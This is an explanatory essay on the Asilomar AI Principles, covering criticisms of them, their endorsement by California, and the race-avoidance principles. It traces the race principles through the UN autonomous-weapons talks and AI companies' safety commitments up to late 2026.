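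In the undated slides, Russell also compared an AI that serves a "nefarious subgroup" with the misuse of synthetic biology and nuclear fission, and suggested strong security, regulation and possibly AI to counter AI. This is close to Lin's view that the problem is partly political. FLI's drafters knew that whose values count was an open question, because Principle 2 lists the choice of values among the "thorny questions" that deserve research funding.

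### Criticisms of the document as a whole

Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI ethics, refused to sign the principles and gave his reasons in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017). He had been a guest in Puerto Rico but was not invited to Asilomar. He thought that people would be unable to see much of what advanced AI did to their lives, so he wanted developers to tell the public the purpose of every advanced system and how it works. Principle 7 calls for explanations only after harm, and Principle 8 only for court decisions. Principle 4 mentions transparency only among researchers and developers.

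Hibbard anticipated the objection that openness would help criminals build dangerous AI. He replied that they would lack the necessary data, and that governments could detect large systems by their use of processors, network capacity and electricity. He accepted that companies and armies would lose some competitive advantage but thought the stakes justified it. His argument also points to a weakness in Principle 10, which does not specify who must be assured that a system is aligned, so a company could satisfy itself of this without telling anyone else what the system was aligned with.

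Hibbard believed that he or his co-authors could have argued for a strong transparency principle if FLI had invited them. In *Asilomar AI Principles*, FLI defends its invitation-only meetings by saying that experts from industry, academia and different parts of the world understand one another better after meeting. But the guests were mostly Americans and Europeans, and Alexander reported that they lacked similar contacts among AI researchers in China and Russia. FLI opened web pages where anyone could discuss the principles, but only after it had settled the text.

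Other critics found the principles too vague. Mind Matters' *Asilomar AI Principles* (2021) dismissed them as "a few vague ethical aspirations" meant to guide control from above. Lin, who did sign, gave a more precise example from Principle 21, which requires efforts to reduce a risk to be "commensurate" with its expected impact. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had only a 0.000001% chance of happening. If it killed all 7.5 billion people then alive, the expected loss would be 75 lives, which might justify only a modest effort. If the calculation also included all the people who would never be born, it could justify almost any expense. The principle does not specify which calculation to use.

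Tegmark replied that many of the principles "have real teeth", and that negating them shows this. For example, anyone who insists that superintelligence is impossible contradicts Principle 19, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI. Some people did hold that view, so his test works there, but it works less well for Principle 14, because hardly anyone argues that AI should benefit as few people as possible. A principle can also exclude an opinion without telling a developer what to do. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with Principle 19 but worried that it implied superhuman AI was close, which he considered a distraction from problems such as job losses.

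The principles also have no means of enforcement, and the Future of Life Institute never claimed that they did. In a passage that the institute reprinted in its newsletter, the organizers hoped the principles would provide "aspirational goals" and material for discussion. Lin thought such norms were much better than nothing, but that people would be "in for a rough ride" if they relied mainly on them.

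### Signatures and the California resolutions

Nearly 2,300 people had signed the principles by the time of an early Gizmodo report, including 880 AI and robotics researchers. By June 2023, 1,797 such researchers and 3,923 others had signed, according to the resolution *ACR 96* (2023), as published by CalMatters. FLI still shows the same total of 5,720, so hardly anyone can have signed since. The researchers' share fell from about 38% to 31%.

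The principles had their greatest political success in California, where Assemblyman Kevin Kiley led the effort to pass ACR 215, a resolution supporting them as guiding values for AI development and public policy. The Assembly passed it on 25 June 2018, according to Plural's *ACR 215* (2018), and the Senate passed it on 30 August by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA ACR215* (2018). The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), names Russell among the signatories and calls the vote historic, but acknowledges that the principles created no enforceable policies.

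A nearly identical resolution, ACR 96, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 0 in August 2023 but died in the Senate's judiciary committee. No organization had registered support or opposition when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it in July 2023. The committee's staff analysis, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), described the principles as intended to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits.

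## The two principles on races and what Russell did about them, 2017 to 2026

Two of the 23 principles are about races. Principle 5 (Race Avoidance) applies to laboratories and companies: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Principle 18 (AI Arms Race) applies mainly to governments and their armed forces: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." In a footnote to *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, Conn (2017) explained that Principle 18 covers only these weapons, and left the race among companies to build AI for a later article on Principle 5.

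The difference affects what anyone can do about the races, because a government can regulate the companies in its own country, but no higher authority can regulate governments.

In 2013, four years before Asilomar, Russell introduced a panel at a large AI conference with slides titled *The Future of AI*. One slide listed "Industrial and military AI race under way" among the reasons to think that researchers would succeed in creating intelligent systems. Russell treated the race as a sign of rapid progress and did not call it a danger in itself. On a later slide, he warned that success would be the biggest event in human history "and perhaps the last".

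By 2015 he was publicly opposing the military race. He signed the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which Toby Walsh had taken the lead in organizing. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a global arms race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, these would need no costly or rare materials, so armies would mass-produce them, and they would then reach the black market, terrorists and dictators. The letter acknowledged the argument that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties among those soldiers, but said it would also make it easier to go to war.

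Principle 18 is weaker than the letter because it does not mention a ban. This may be because each principle needed the support of 90% of participants, some of whom could have wanted to avoid a race without wanting a treaty. Dan Weld told Conn that the principle bothered him because it had no "operational form". He said that it takes two to race, and that each side could blame the other while making its own weapons more accurate. Bart Selman thought that whether countries can avoid a race may be a much harder question than whether they should.

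### Why good intentions are not enough

At Asilomar, some of the political scientists and lawyers applied the same reasoning to superintelligence. Scott Alexander reported on Slate Star Codex that if two teams are equally close to building it and the first to finish gains a large advantage, both will probably skip safety testing. He thought this called for regulation within countries and cooperation between them.

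An example with made-up numbers shows how this can happen even when both developers would prefer to be careful. Developers A and B are each about to release a powerful system, and being first is worth 10. If both test their systems or both skip testing, each has an even chance of being first, which is worth 5 on average. If only one skips testing, that one is first. An untested system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster that lowers each developer's payoff by 20, so releasing one lowers each payoff by 4 on average.

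| | B tests | B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets −4, B gets 6 |
| A skips testing | A gets 6, B gets −4 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by skipping testing, whether B tests (6 instead of 5) or skips it (1 instead of −4). B faces the same choice, so both skip testing and get 1 each, though each would have got 5 if both had tested.

Signing Principle 5 does not change these numbers. It can change the outcome only if breaking the promise carries a penalty, such as lost reputation, staff or customers. Suppose this penalty is 3. A developer that skips testing while its rival tests now gets 3, so it would rather test and get 5. But if its rival skips, the developer gets −2 by skipping too and still gets −4 by testing. It should therefore test only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to test. The penalty would have to be above 5 for a developer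 to test regardless of what it expected its rival to do.

A signature can still be useful in that middle range, because it gives each developer some reason to expect the other to test. It is less useful if they cannot check. Susan Schneider, a philosopher who works on advanced AI, saw a problem in countries and corporations with "a stake in secrecy", as she told Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*

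Persuading developers that the danger is greater, as Russell tried to do, has a similar effect. If a disaster would reduce each developer's payoff by 30 instead of 20, each prefers to test as long as the other does. But a developer that expects its rival to skip testing still does better by skipping too, with a payoff of −1 instead of −6, because its own testing would not prevent a disaster caused by the rival.

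This is why Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who commented on Principle 5, was only partly right when he told Conn that cutting corners on safety is "really just an act of selfishness". That fits a developer that skips testing when its rival is being careful. But a developer may also skip testing because it sincerely fears that a careless rival will otherwise win, even if that fear is also convenient.

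Patrick Lin asked Conn how anyone would get people to cooperate. He thought they needed a shared culture first, and doubted that AI had one. Doctors, lawyers and architects must train and be licensed, which helps their professions impose codes of ethics. Anyone who can write code can work on AI, and the field draws on several disciplines with different habits. Lin's point is a good one, but a professional code would probably have had a limited effect, since a company's executives usually decide whether to release a system. Susan Craw, an AI professor, thought Principle 5 would be difficult to police unless people accepted it.

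### *Slaughterbots* and the UN talks

Russell's best-known contribution to the campaign against autonomous weapons is *Slaughterbots*, a short film that he and FLI released in November 2017, ten months after Asilomar. In the film, swarms of palm-sized drones carrying explosive charges hunt down and kill student protesters and members of Congress. Danny Fortson, who interviewed Russell for the London *Times* when *Human Compatible* was new, reported that Russell considered autonomous weapons "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons". Russell's main worry was that two people with a truck could launch millions of such drones, whereas an attack of that size with rifles would need an army. He also told Fortson that the Swiss defence department had built its own version of the weapon after seeing the film, to find out whether it could.

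Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, objected to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2017). He doubted that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that people would have no defence against them, or that terrorists could get them in such quantities. He also thought a treaty would do little to stop terrorists, because the technology was already widely available.

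Russell replied within weeks, together with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of FLI. They stood by the film's warning about scale. This is the stronger part of their case, because a treaty that stopped arms manufacturers from making such drones could prevent attacks by millions of them, even if an amateur could still build ten.

The war in Ukraine has since supported parts of both arguments. The two armies use small explosive drones in enormous numbers, so Russell was right that they would be cheap and that states would want them. Most still have human pilots, however, and both armies defend themselves with nets and radio jamming, much as Scharre expected. But jamming also gives armies a reason to want more autonomous drones, because a drone that chooses its own target does not need a radio link.

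The film was part of a campaign for a treaty. Countries had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In December 2016 they agreed to set up a formal group of experts. Lin saw this as slow but real progress. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

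In 2025 the UN General Assembly held its first meeting on autonomous weapons, in New York. Campaigners hoped it would cover issues the convention leaves out, such as human rights and the weapons' use by armed groups, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to agree on binding rules by 2026. By August 2026, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross considered a race towards greater autonomy "already well underway", according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Principle 18 was meant to prevent such a race.

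The experts finished their work early on 5 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), they also agreed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version did not mention ethics, the design and development of weapons, or whether a system is predictable and reliable. Even so, 76 countries now supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's members, more than half.

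On 23 September, ministers and UN officials met in New York at a forum that FLI sponsored with six governments, the Red Cross and others. The Austrian foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, said the convention's review conference in November must decide to begin negotiations. Nigeria's defence minister, Christopher Musa, wanted rules that would also assure states that restraint would not harm their security, an assurance the two developers in the example lack. The Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes four officials and an FLI staff member but does not mention Russell.

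The review conference did not give them what they wanted. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the changes to the proposal over the last days:

| Time | What countries were considering |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, with majority support |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
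| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", largely to spell out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiating an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborating" an instrument by consensus, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. But the outcome is undisputed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that countries had agreed to work on a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called this a "significant achievement".

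Tegmark urged frustrated governments to take the issue to an assembly "where their voices will be heard". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he also said that such weapons were already killing civilians. ABC News was more cautious. It reported that activists knew of some strikes by drones acting independently, but that nobody had yet deployed such drones widely.

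Moving the talks would remove the veto. Governments moved the landmine talks in the 1990s and produced a treaty that most countries joined, though Russia, China and the United States did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons could make them less respectable and harder to buy, but it would do less to stop an arms race if the leading military powers stayed out.

### From asking developers to cooperate to asking governments to stop them

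FLI did not make a comparable film about Principle 5, and for several years Russell's main answer to unsafe development was a technical proposal to build machines that remain uncertain about what people want. In March 2023 he signed FLI's open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter cited the Asilomar AI Principles, quoting Principle 20, on managing advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", rather than Principle 5. FLI has counted 31,810 signatures.

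The request was a sensible answer to the problem in the example, because no developer would have fallen behind if all of them had paused together. But the letter gave developers no way to check on one another and set no penalty for carrying on. The signatories did want governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to pause. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, who had also signed, launched his own AI company, xAI, that summer.

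In 2025 Russell also signed FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which now has more than 100,000 signatories. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. This goes further than the 2017 Asilomar principles. Principle 23 allows the development of superintelligence if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits all humanity. Governments would also have to enforce a prohibition, whereas Principle 5 relies on developers' goodwill.

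In June 2026 Russell warned that AI could wipe out humanity and that people were losing control of it, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). At Asilomar he had also warned about losing control, but of machines that did not yet exist.

### What the companies did

Several Asilomar attendees, including Musk, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, led the companies that later raced hardest. In 2017 Musk gave the usual reason for racing, in a remark that Conn quoted. He said companies "kind of have to race" because a competitor would otherwise crush them.

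OpenAI made the most specific promise in the spirit of Principle 5. In its 2018 charter, it said it would stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level AI before it did, and would start assisting that project. This would have ended a race between two developers, but OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival qualified.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that by July 2026 companies were giving up some of their safety promises. It described an FLI assessment in which seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The companies did worst on preventing existential catastrophe. The reviewers credited them with some work, such as monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but thought it would not keep a sufficiently capable system under control. One caveat to the grades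 is that FLI has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks. Still, four companies, including Musk's xAI, did not answer FLI's safety survey, which falls short of active cooperation.

Anthropic, which Amodei founded with other former OpenAI staff in 2021, is the most instructive case because it had promised more than most. Its safety policy had committed it to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others carried on with weaker protections.

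The example partly supports this argument. A developer that tests while its rival skips testing gets −4, and the disaster is no less likely. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, as Weld feared armies would. The argument also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its rivals, which its own staff can easily believe but outsiders have difficulty judging.

Anthropic did keep to a different limit that month, refusing to let the US military use its models for fully autonomous weapons even after the Department of War gave it an ultimatum. This was a rare case of a company accepting a disadvantage to uphold something close to Principle 18. In a response published by the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark said that people's safety "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and that lawmakers should write such limits into law.

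Anthropic has since argued that AI developers should slow down together. In June 2026 it published an essay urging society to retain the ability to pause AI development, according to *Could the AI arms race realistically put humanity at risk?* (Donnelly, 2026). In September Amodei called for developers to pace their progress jointly. Principle 5 is about cooperation, so a joint slowdown is closer to it than a unilateral pause would be, but Anthropic wouldn't have to slow down until its competitors agreed.

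According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories of a statement that the Center for AI Safety organized on 18 November called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organizers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop the unilateral pause. The same day, the Future of Life Institute published a statement on its website titled "Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement". In September, heads of state had jointly called for control of the most advanced models, and the institute's policy director, Mark Brakel, had responded on its website with a statement titled "We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement".
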